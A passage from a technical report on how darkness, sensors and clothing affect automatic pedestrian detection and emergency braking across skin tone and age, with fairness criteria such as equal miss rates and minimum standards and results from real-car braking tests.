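| Light coat | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 3.7 |
| Dark coat | 1,000 | 31 | 2 | 0.6 |

By day, the signal from both coats is far above the noise, but at night a pixel on the dark coat contains more noise than signal. The light coat's signal-to-noise ratio is about three times the dark coat's by day but six times at night, because read noise matters most where there is least light. Darkness therefore degrades images of dark surfaces more than images of light ones, which is the main physical reason to expect a skin-tone gap at night.

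A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. In a thirtieth of a second, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres, about a tenth of the width of their body. The blur is much greater when the car carrying the camera turns. If it turns at 20 degrees per second, the same exposure smears a person 20 metres away over 23 centimetres, and a person 50 metres away over 58 centimetres, which is more than the width of their body.

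When the headlights are the only light, a pedestrian twice as far away receives a quarter of the light per square metre and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects only a sixteenth as many photons from them. Low beams also point downwards, so they light a distant person's legs better than their head. The light that street lamps cast on a pedestrian, by contrast, doesn't depend on where the car is.

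The camera's processing can remove further detail before the detector receives the image. Cameras usually set the exposure from the brightness of the whole scene, so oncoming headlights can shorten it and leave a pedestrian darker. Noise reduction averages neighbouring pixels, which makes a picture look cleaner but can erase the faint edge of a sleeve.

### Brightness and contrast

A detector needs a difference between the person and the background, not brightness as such. For one pixel on each, the difference relative to the noise is

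contrast-to-noise ratio = |S_person − S_background| ÷ √(S_person + S_background + 2r²)

With the night-time numbers above, a light coat (20 electrons) in front of a dark hedge (2 electrons) has a ratio of 18 ÷ √40, or 2.8. A dark coat in front of a lit wall that gives 20 electrons has the same ratio. The difficult cases are a dark coat in front of the hedge and a light coat in front of the wall, where the ratio is zero.

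Street lighting can make either dark or light surfaces easier to see, depending on where the lamp is. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends placing lamps at least 3 metres before a crosswalk, so that approaching drivers see pedestrians as brighter than the background (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). A lamp beyond the crosswalk makes pedestrians appear as silhouettes, which are clearest when the person is dark.

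A detector can reduce the effect of noise in single pixels by combining many pixels. Averaging over 100 pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. This helps most with people close to the car, and least with distant people and children, who cover fewer pixels.

### How much skin is visible at 50 metres

Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026, *Descriptor*) present 4,000 pairs of colour and thermal images from roads around Grenoble. They estimate that a car travelling at about 100 km/h has to detect a pedestrian from 50 metres away to brake in time. Their colour camera has 1,448 pixels across a 45-degree view, so an adult 1.75 metres tall would appear about 61 pixels tall in the image from 50 metres away.

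By the same geometry, the whole figure covers roughly 700 pixels. The face takes up about 25 of them and the hands together about another 25, so skin makes up around 7% of a person in a coat and long trousers. Many detectors shrink the image to 640 pixels across before processing it, which would leave about 5 pixels for the face.

Clothing also varies more in brightness than skin. On the 0 to 100 lightness scale described earlier, skin with a value of 65 reflects about 34% of visible light, and skin with a value of 40 reflects about 11%. Fabrics range from around 5% for black to 80% for white. Changing from the lighter skin to the darker lowers the average reflectance of the whole figure by 0.07 × 23, or 1.6 percentage points. Changing from a white outfit to a black one lowers it by about 70 points, and changing from mid-grey (20%) to dark grey (10%) lowers it by 9.

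These numbers support the earlier argument that skin tone should matter much less for detecting whole bodies than for detecting faces, at least in winter. When a pedestrian wears a T-shirt and shorts, however, skin makes up about a third of the figure, and the same difference in skin tone changes the average reflectance by about 8 points, nearly as much as the change between the two greys. Bare legs may be especially important because low beams light the legs best and because, in measurements by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, hiding a leg joint raised the miss rate far more than hiding part of the head.

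Skin could also matter when clothing provides no contrast. For someone dressed in black in front of a dark hedge, at the night-time light level used above, the contrast-to-noise ratio averaged over the face's 25 pixels is about 10 for the lighter skin and 2.5 for the darker. In front of the lit wall, the darker skin has the higher ratio, about 12 compared with 4.5 for the lighter. These figures don't translate directly into miss rates, because a small bright patch is not enough to recognise a person. But they are a reason for an audit to look for a skin-tone gap among people in dark clothes against dark backgrounds, which an average over all pedestrians could hide.

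The available evidence is against another objection, that a detector may rely on heads and faces more than their size suggests. Crowded training images could encourage this, because the head is often the only unobstructed part of a person. For *R-LiViT*, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) recorded three German intersections from a mast 4.5 metres high and blurred the faces for privacy. They trained three detectors on the blurred images and again on the originals, then tested both versions on unblurred images. Average precision for people differed by no more than 0.6 points. Detectors evidently don't need facial detail to find distant people, but blurring mostly preserves the colour of a face, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone.

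### Near-infrared cameras

Near-infrared light has wavelengths just beyond visible red, from about 700 to 1,000 nanometres, and ordinary camera chips can record it if the maker leaves out the filter that normally blocks it. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs less light at longer wavelengths, so light and dark skin look more alike in near-infrared images than in colour ones. Many black dyes also absorb little near-infrared light, so a coat that looks black to a driver may appear pale grey in a near-infrared image.

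In *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism*, Li, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied clothes that are nearly the same colour as the road. In one of their street images, a garment and the asphalt look identical in colour but reflect near-infrared light very differently. From 128 narrow wavelength bands, they selected two visible bands and one near-infrared band, at 895 nanometres. In images made from these three bands, the perceived colour difference between road users and their background was about 3.5 times as large as in ordinary colour images.

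They measured how well the materials could be told apart, not how many people a detector found, and they chose the bands using samples photographed in daylight. Sunlight contains plenty of near-infrared light, but white LED headlights emit very little, so at night the camera needs a separate infrared lamp, whose light weakens with distance just as a headlight's does. Narrow bands make the shortage worse because each one admits less light.

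### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras measure long-wave infrared radiation, which objects emit according to their temperature, so the cameras work without any light. Skin of every tone emits this radiation almost equally well, so a thermal image should contain almost no information about skin tone. The image still depends on clothing. The outside of a thick coat is close to air temperature, so the wearer's face and hands appear warmest.

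Thermal cameras have a problem in warm weather because a person stands out less as the surroundings approach body temperature. The images from Grenoble cover air temperatures from 3.7 to 30 °C, and Arbez and colleagues warn of this loss of contrast. A pedestrian's size in the image also still matters. On their two thermal cameras, an adult at 50 metres is about 29 or 41 pixels tall, and a child one metre tall at the same distance is only about 16 or 23. Replacing a colour camera with a thermal one could therefore remove a skin-tone gap but leave the age gap unchanged, or even widen it if the thermal camera has fewer pixels.

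Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether detectors find more people in thermal images than in colour images. Arbez and colleagues trained a small YOLOv8 detector on each type. On their own test images, average precision for people was 60% with thermal images and 51% with colour. On LLVIP, a collection of surveillance images taken mostly at night, it was 96% with thermal and 54% with colour when the detector was trained on LLVIP alone. After training on four collections together, the LLVIP scores were 96% with thermal and 97% with colour, so the large difference came from the training rather than from what the cameras recorded.

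The comparison on the Grenoble images has another weakness. Annotators labelled the two types of image separately, so people they couldn't see in the colour images don't count as misses for the colour detector. This probably makes the thermal camera's advantage look too small. (Two of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes the thermal sensors.)

At the German intersections, colour images gave better results than thermal ones even at night. The thermal camera had a lower resolution, and most of the objects were small. Combining the two still helped to find people. The table shows the average recall for people at night, across a range of overlap requirements, in the tests by Mirlach and colleagues.

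| Detector | Colour | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 38.3% | 25.6% | 44.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 37.8% | 31.8% | 45.3% |
| RT-DETR | 34.2% | 28.7% | 41.1% |

The combination raised recall by about 7 points at night and 4 by day. Some of this gain is automatic, because the researchers merged the boxes from both detectors, and more boxes will match more people. For Faster R-CNN, average precision across all object types fell at night, from 25.0% to 20.5%.

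Thermal cameras are also harder to fit to a car. Glass blocks long-wave infrared, so the camera can't sit behind the windscreen. Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) had to mount theirs on the roof, and they note in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* that most cars on the road have only colour cameras.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar sends out laser pulses, usually in the near-infrared, and times their return to build a set of three-dimensional points. Because it supplies its own light, it works much the same by day and at night. The number of points that come back from a person depends on their size, their distance and how well their clothes reflect the laser's wavelength, and this reflectance may have little to do with the clothes' visible colour. A child one metre tall with an adult's proportions has about a third of an adult's outline area and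 so returns about a third as many points.

Sparse points seriously limit lidar detection. The best of three lidar detectors that Mirlach and colleagues tested had an average precision of 23% for pedestrians and 58% for cars, at a 3D overlap threshold of 0.5. They did not separate day from night. Rain and fog also weaken the laser pulses.

Radar measures an object's distance and speed using radio waves, which pass through most clothing and reflect from the body. Neither skin tone nor coat colour should therefore have any noticeable effect on the signal. However, a small body reflects less than a large one, and radar resolves too little detail to distinguish a pedestrian reliably from other objects. Many braking systems therefore use a camera to confirm what the radar detects, so the camera's weaknesses in the dark still affect the result.

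In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) tested a simple way to confirm radar detections with a camera, using a golf cart. The radar located an obstacle up to 25 metres away, and the software checked whether at least 2.5% of the pixels in that part of the camera image were edges. In 92 image regions from evening drives, recall was 100% but precision was 27%, compared with about 77% by day. They attribute the drop to additional edges from street lights and reflective surfaces.

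The published percentages and totals suggest instead that precision fell in the evening because the sample contained fewer real obstacles. They imply that only 14 of the 92 evening regions contained one, compared with 145 of the 225 daytime regions. The software wrongly confirmed 38 of the 78 empty regions in the evening (49%) and 42 of the 80 by day (53%), so it was no more prone to false alarms in the evening. This is the same effect of group size described earlier for average precision.

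The perfect recall is also less impressive than it looks. With 14 obstacles, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 78% to 100%. The obstacles included objects as well as people, and the sample excluded anyone the radar had failed to locate.

No published audit appears to compare the miss rates of thermal, lidar or radar detectors by skin tone, age or sex. The datasets from Grenoble and the German intersections label road users by type but not by demographic group, and blurred faces make it harder to add those labels later. The expectation that these sensors have little or no skin-tone gap is therefore based on physics rather than direct measurement.

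### Braking tests with reflective clothing

Reflective clothing makes people much easier for human drivers to see. Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*, a guide for parents, gives visibility distances of 25 metres for dark clothes, 40 for light clothes and 140 for reflective ones. Reflective clothing does not always help automatic emergency braking in the same way.

Kidd and Spivey, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting (0, 10 or 20 lux) and used four outfits: all black, white, black with a reflective jacket, and black with reflective strips at the joints, where they help human drivers recognise a walking person. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Subaru Forester in 2% of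 53. The table shows how much the cars, with their low beams on, slowed down before impact.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No braking at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 lux | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| White | Some braking at 10 and 20 lux | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | No braking | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
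| Reflective strips | No braking | No braking | 100% in all runs but one |

Brightness alone can't explain these results. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed much more for black clothing than for white, perhaps because the white figure stood out less against a lit crosswalk. The reflective strips made the mannequin brighter, yet neither the Honda nor the Mazda braked for it. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole person. The strips may also have dazzled the camera and left the rest of the body too dark.

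Radar did not solve the problem. Two of the three cars had it, so at least one of the two that performed badly had it. The Forester's system is built around a pair of cameras, so it is probably the one without radar. The test covers only three cars, with at most three runs for each combination of conditions, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. But if a car never brakes for a particular outfit under any lighting, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

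In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published similar results for six newer cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Hesse (2026) reports in *ADAC-Studie* that all six stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the dummy wore standard reflective workwear, almost all braked too late or not at all. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed to detect it when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

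ADAC suspects that the fault lies in the software that classifies road users rather than in the sensors, and thinks that updates could fix many of the failures. Auto24's *Системы экстренного торможения не видят людей в светоотражающей одежде* adds that reflectors placed low on the body caused the trouble. This would explain why the vest, which covers only the upper body, didn't cause any. The results can't be used to rank the cars, because ADAC chose a separate test speed for each one. If it chose the speed at which each car could just stop for a dummy in dark clothes, success with dark clothes was guaranteed, and only the failures with reflective clothing are informative. Neither Hesse nor Auto24 gives the number of runs.

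These failures could create gaps between groups that are unrelated to skin or body size. Road workers, police officers and children wear reflective clothing or carry reflective bags more often than other people. A street audit of an affected car might find that it misses children more often than adults at night, even though it would stop for a child in a dark coat. The advice to wear reflective clothing remains sound, since humans still do most of the driving.

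### Combining sensors

How a vehicle combines its sensors can matter as much as which sensors it has. Suppose a camera misses 30% of pedestrians in group 1 and 20% in group 0 at night, a gap of 10 points, while a radar misses 10% of each group, independently of the camera. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 3% of group 1 and 2% of group 0, and the gap shrinks to 1 point. If it brakes only when both sensors detect someone, it misses 37% and 28%, a gap of 9 points. Under the first rule, the car detects more people but also brakes for either sensor's false alarms.

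The sensors' failures are not independent. A small child far away covers few pixels, returns few lidar points and reflects a weak radar signal, so adding sensors should reduce an age gap less than a skin-tone gap. A second sensor can also introduce a new gap. For example, a thermal camera might miss members of one group more often because they wear thicker coats.

The size and direction of a night-time gap should therefore change with the sensors, even for the same pedestrians on the same street. With a colour camera, a skin-tone gap should be largest for people with bare limbs or dark clothes, and it should reverse where the background is brighter than the pedestrian. With thermal cameras, lidar or radar, the gap should nearly disappear unless a colour camera has to confirm the detection. A gap measured with a colour camera alone does not show how large the gap is in a vehicle with several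 sensors, or which group that vehicle misses more often.

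## Whether error rates should be equal

The size and causes of a gap do not settle whether it is unfair. The argument for equal miss rates assumes that being missed is the harm that matters. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, consider equal opportunity suitable where people agree on the true answer and the overwhelming harm comes from false negatives, as in cancer screening. Pedestrian detection seems to meet these conditions. A person is either in the road or not, and false alarms rarely hurt pedestrians, though the sudden braking they cause can hurt people in the car or behind it.

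Another part of the argument is that pedestrians did not choose the system. A driver buys the car and benefits from its automation, and a loan applicant at least chooses to approach the bank, but a pedestrian can avoid detectors only by staying off the street. The people who impose the risk therefore owe pedestrians protection, though this does not yet show that the protection must be equal.

The argument requires equal error rates only because of its last premise, that no group should bear more of the system's errors than another, especially because of something its members can't change, such as skin tone or age. Someone could accept the other premises but reject this one, and hold that a carmaker owes every pedestrian a low miss rate but not the same one. Suppose automatic braking prevents 60% of collisions with adults and 50% of those with children. Children benefit less, but they are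 still much safer with the system than without it. If a rule kept the system off the road until the figures matched, some children would die in collisions it would have prevented.

### One threshold for everyone

A detector normally applies the same confidence threshold to every candidate box. This looks like equal treatment, but it usually produces unequal miss rates when the groups' scores are distributed differently. Suppose the network's raw scores for real pedestrians follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2.0 for group 0 and 1.7 for group 1. The miss rate is the share of the curve below the threshold:

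miss rate = Φ(threshold − mean)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table also assumes that empty background has a mean score of −2 and the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Miss rate, group 0 | Miss rate, group 1 | Gap (points) | False alarms per 1,000 empty positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 11.5% | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 3.1 | 14 |

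Lowering the threshold reduces misses in both groups and narrows the difference between their miss rates, but it more than doubles the false alarms. The ratio between the miss rates also grows slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9. Missing 6.7% of each group would require a threshold of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, but the detector can't set thresholds by group without a group label for every candidate box. It could instead use a lower threshold for small boxes or dark parts of the image. That would help it detect many children and dimly lit people without classifying anyone by group, but it would also cause more false alarms in those places.

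Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, a problem economists and statisticians call infra-marginality. A double standard shows in how the decision-maker treats people right at the threshold, but an error rate also depends on how many people are far from it. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police who search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and Black drivers of either 1% or 50%. Searches therefore find contraband on 75% of the white drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched. The police seem to search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, although they apply the same rule to everyone. Simoiu and colleagues also analyzed records of 4.5 million traffic stops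 in North Carolina and found that the problem distorts results in practice.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, turn this into a general objection to equal error rates. In one example, doctors follow a recommendation to screen anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%. They would test 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it, because Asian Americans have a higher risk overall. Equalising the two rates would mean testing some low-risk people and not testing others at higher risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest total benefit has unequal false-positive rates.

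Only part of this objection holds when every case is truly a pedestrian. A gap in miss rates still does not prove that the detector applies a double standard. But a single threshold for diabetes tests serves each patient, because someone at very low risk is better off without the test. A pedestrian in the road is never better off undetected, however low their score. A higher threshold mainly benefits the people in the car, by reducing needless stops. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) acknowledge in the first version of their paper that threshold rules rest on the assumption that errors are equally harmful for everyone, and that these rules have limited value when a decision about one person has large effects on others.

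Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that designers can do little about the distribution of risk, because policy goals and the available data largely determine it. Carmakers have more freedom, because a pedestrian's score depends on how much evidence the camera and the network extract from the scene. A manufacturer can fit a better camera, add a thermal one or collect more night-time training images.

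They also argue that unequal error rates need not mean a model has poorer information about one group. They used a model to predict violent reoffending from court records in Broward County, Florida. It ranked Black and white defendants by risk about equally well, but its false-positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. In the data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. In pedestrian detection, places can have a similar effect. If a detector has learned that people rarely walk along motorways, it will need stronger evidence to report a person there. It will then have a higher miss rate for a group that walks along motorways more than others do, even if the images of each group are equally clear. Comparing the groups in the same places would remove this part of the gap.

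### The impossibility theorems

Equal error rates can also conflict with other reasonable demands. The best-known case is COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two findings are connected:

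FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share who reoffend. PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative rates can't both be equal, unless the software never produces a false positive. In the Broward County data on COMPAS, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. For example, if both groups had a PPV of 60% and a false-negative rate of 30%, the false-positive rate would have to be 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

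Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% are positive cases
- balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups
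- balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups

All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold even approximately only when the data are close to one of these two cases.

Neither theorem transfers directly to pedestrian detection, because both need a base rate for each group. Empty background and false alarms belong to no group, and everyone with a group label is a real pedestrian. Each group's base rate p is therefore 1, and Chouldechova's formula divides by zero. Nobody can check calibration or balance for the negative class by group, either. So a manufacturer can't cite these theorems as proof that equal miss rates are impossible.

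The theorems do apply to software that predicts what a pedestrian will do next. Suppose 10% of the children and 5% of the adults waiting at a kerb step into the road. For both groups, half of the software's predictions that someone will step out are correct, and it misses 20% of the people who do. By Chouldechova's formula, it must give a false warning for 8.9% of the children who stay on the kerb and 4.2% of the adults who stay.

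### Levelling down

A detector can have equal miss rates for two groups and still work badly for both. Of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, CSP had the smallest skin-tone gap at night, but it missed about 92% of the pedestrians in each group. Someone who chose a detector only by the size of the gap would pick CSP over YOLOX, which missed less than 8% of each group.

In philosophy and law, levelling down means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a hypothetical screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can start by flagging more borderline Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary tests. Once they are unwilling to accept more unnecessary tests, they can still shrink the gap by no longer flagging some white patients, but this leaves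 more cancers untreated and helps nobody.

Fairness software can narrow a gap by making results worse for the better-off group because standard methods search for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing the lowest-confidence decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate solution raises recall in one group and lowers it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and both narrowed gaps partly by making results worse for the better-off group.

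The results for image recognition are more troubling. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on photographs of celebrities. Every method reduced accuracy even for the group with the lower accuracy, and all but one reduced the true-positive rate. Large networks make almost no errors on their training images, so error rates on those images are already nearly equal across groups, and enforcing equality on them does little to equalize error rates on new images. Zietlow and colleagues had more success adding synthetic training images for whichever group was doing worst. In a test with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the attribute being classified, accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

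Meta's ad delivery system, which is already in use, has had similar effects. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads so that the audience would better match the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced disparities on the settlement's own measures but made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

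Levelling down can be defensible as a temporary way to force a change. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing all marriage licences during a dispute over whether same-sex couples could marry. A regulator might likewise keep a detector off the road until it worked acceptably for children. Permanently missing more adults is much harder to justify, because detecting one pedestrian does not stop a detector from detecting another. Training can involve trade-offs between groups, but in those cases the adults' loss at least brings a gain for children.

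### Other standards

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, propose choosing the model whose worst-off group has the lowest error rate. They consider only Pareto-efficient models, meaning those for which no other model lowers one group's error rate without raising another's.

The detector with the lowest worst-group miss rate does at least as well for every group as any detector with equal miss rates. If a detector with equal miss rates misses 10% of pedestrians in every group, the first detector misses at most 10% in its worst group, and therefore at most 10% in every other group. A Pareto-efficient detector with equal miss rates also has the lowest possible worst-group miss rate. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves a similar result for training objectives in general.

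Martinez and colleagues train a single model on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjust the weights. This approach requires group labels only during training, which makes it more practical for pedestrian detection than separate thresholds. But Wilson and colleagues narrowed the gap in AP75 only slightly with fixed weights, so better weighting may not achieve much by itself.

A minimum standard would instead require the detector to find at least a certain share of the pedestrians in every group. In a test on census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues gradually raised the minimum share of each group that should receive a positive prediction. The rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. This avoided levelling down but reduced accuracy more than imposing equality directly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas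 by requiring equality and setting a baseline for each group. If the baseline is the group's current result, no group can end up worse off than it is now.

Both standards need a limit on false positives. Zietlow and colleagues warn that a model can easily raise the worst group's true-positive rate by producing many of them.

A further possibility is to equalise the risk of injury, which also depends on how often people encounter cars and how badly a collision hurts them:

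risk of injury = encounters × miss rate × chance of injury after a miss

Suppose two detectors produce the same number of false alarms. Detector A misses 4% of adults and 10% of children, and detector B misses 8% of adults and 9% of children. Each detector encounters 900 adults and 100 children. To compare injury risks, suppose also that each adult encounters twice as many cars after dark as each child, and that a miss is equally dangerous for adults and children.

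| Criterion | Detector A | Detector B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal miss rates | Gap of 6 points | Gap of 1 point | B |
| Lowest miss rate for the worst group | 10% | 9% | B |
| At most 10% for every group, then fewest misses | Passes, 46 misses | Passes, 81 misses | A |
| Equal risk of injury (children : adults) | 10 : 8 | 9 : 16 | A |

Detector B finds one more child than A but misses 36 more adults. Minimising the worst group's error favours B regardless of how many more adults it misses, which is hard to accept when the gain for children is so small. Under the equality criterion, B would even improve if its miss rate for adults rose from 8% to 9%, because its miss rates for adults and children would then be equal. Martinez and colleagues' method would rule out this change because it harms adults without helping children.

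The minimum standard avoids both problems, but its result depends on the limit. With a maximum miss rate of 9.5% instead of 10%, only B passes. Someone has to decide openly how many misses are tolerable, which Mittelstadt and colleagues regard as an advantage.

Equalising injury risk comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but it lets a detector miss children more often because few of them are out after dark, which leaves those who are out at greater risk. This approach also requires data on how much each group walks at night, which the United States does not have.

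Of these options, a minimum standard for every group best fits the claim that people are owed protection from a system they did not choose. If a detector meets that standard but still misses one group more often than others, that is a reason to look for ways to detect that group better. A detector should not get credit for closing the gap by missing more people in the other groups.

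## From missed detections to collisions, vehicle tests and rules

A miss rate describes single images, but a car approaching a pedestrian records many. At ten images a second, a three-second approach gives about 30 chances to detect the person. Whether a gap in miss rates between groups leads to a gap in collisions depends on how the misses are spread across people.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in each image, and the car needs to find a person in at least one of five images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But misses of the same person are correlated across images. Suppose one person in twenty wears a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, and the detector never finds them. If it misses each other person in 5.3% of images, independently, the average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector misses just over 5% of people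 in all five images.

| Hypothetical group | Miss rate in single images | Never detected | Missed in all five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | nobody | 0.001% |
| B | 16% | nobody | 0.01% |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Groups A and B have a gap of 6 points in single images, but it almost disappears over five images. Groups A and C have no gap in single images, yet the car never detects 5% of the people in group C. An auditor with labelled video could count the people the detector fails to find before the car reaches them. The audits that used BDD100K could not do this, because each image comes from a different clip.

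### How late the first reliable detection comes

Cars do not usually brake for a single box. Tracking software links the boxes from successive images and waits for several of them before it treats an object as real. This removes many false alarms but takes time. If the software needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds the person with probability p in each image independently, the average wait is

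number of images = (1 ÷ p³ − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

This is 3.7 images at a miss rate of 10%, 6.4 at 30% and 14 at 50%. At ten images a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 5, 9 and 19 metres in that time. A higher miss rate therefore means that the car travels farther before detection, even if it eventually detects everyone.

The distance a car needs to stop is

stopping distance = v · t + v² ÷ (2a)

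where v is the speed, t the delay between a reliable detection and full braking, and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 metres.

Suppose the detector can detect a person only once they reach a certain height in pixels. A 1.2-metre child reaches that height at two thirds of the distance that a 1.8-metre adult does. If the car first reliably detects the adult at 24 metres, it first reliably detects the child at 16 metres.

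| Speed | Stopping distance | Adult detected at 24 m | Child detected at 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | Car stops | Car stops |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | Car stops | Impact at 25 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 33.4 m | Impact at 44 km/h | Impact at 60 km/h |

The same eight metres make no difference at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h they are the reason the car hits the child and not the adult. At 70 km/h the car hits both, but it hits the child harder. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car would need 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and would hit the adult too.

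### Real cars at night

NHTSA tested six cars in 2023 with an adult dummy, by day and in near-total darkness. It published the results with its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The table shows the highest speed, in km/h, at which each car avoided the dummy in the dark with its low beams on. The highest speed tested is in brackets.

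| Car | Dummy crossing (60) | Dummy standing (55) | Dummy walking along the road (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Pathfinder | 60 | 20 | None |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| BMW iX | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Mazda CX-90 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

By day, all six cars avoided the standing dummy at 55 km/h. In the dark, high beams helped a great deal, and with them on, only the Pathfinder and the Ioniq fell short in any of the three scenarios. The cars differed widely, as cars also did in the tests by Kidd and Spivey. For a pedestrian on a dark road, the model of the approaching car probably matters more than any skin-tone gap measured so far.

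In its rule, NHTSA cites a 2022 IIHS estimate, based on crash records, that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. The IIHS study found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting. AutoVision News' *NHTSA Finalizes AEB Ruling With New Requirements for Speed & Nighttime Detection* describes this finding more broadly, saying the systems were ineffective at night or on poorly lit roads.

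The cars in that study were older than those on sale now, and IIHS has since added night-time runs to its pedestrian test. Nearly all new vehicles in the United States now have AEB. In December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a pledge to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, vans and pickups. But the pledge only requires the system to slow the car somewhat before it hits another vehicle, for instance by 5 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph. The pledge does not cover pedestrians, although IIHS notes that current systems can typically detect them.

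Robotaxis have more sensors and no human driver. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. This is strong evidence that a system built from imperfect detectors can protect pedestrians well, but some groups may benefit less than others. An average reduction of 92% could combine, say, a 94% reduction for adults with a much smaller one for children.

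None of these figures distinguishes pedestrians by skin tone, age or sex. Researchers could break them down by age and sex without new tests, since police reports usually record both. They would compare cars with and without AEB and calculate the percentage reduction in crashes separately for children and adults. If both kinds of car encounter the same mix of people, the comparison would not need the missing data on how far each group walks, because that distance cancels out. But night-time crashes with children are rare, so such a study would need many years of records.

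### Do commercial systems share the flaws?

When the first version of Li and colleagues' paper appeared, co-author Jie Zhang argued that its results applied to cars on the road. Manufacturers keep their detection software secret, Zhang said in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), but they usually build it on the same open-source systems that the paper tested, so "we can be quite sure" that it has the same problems with bias.

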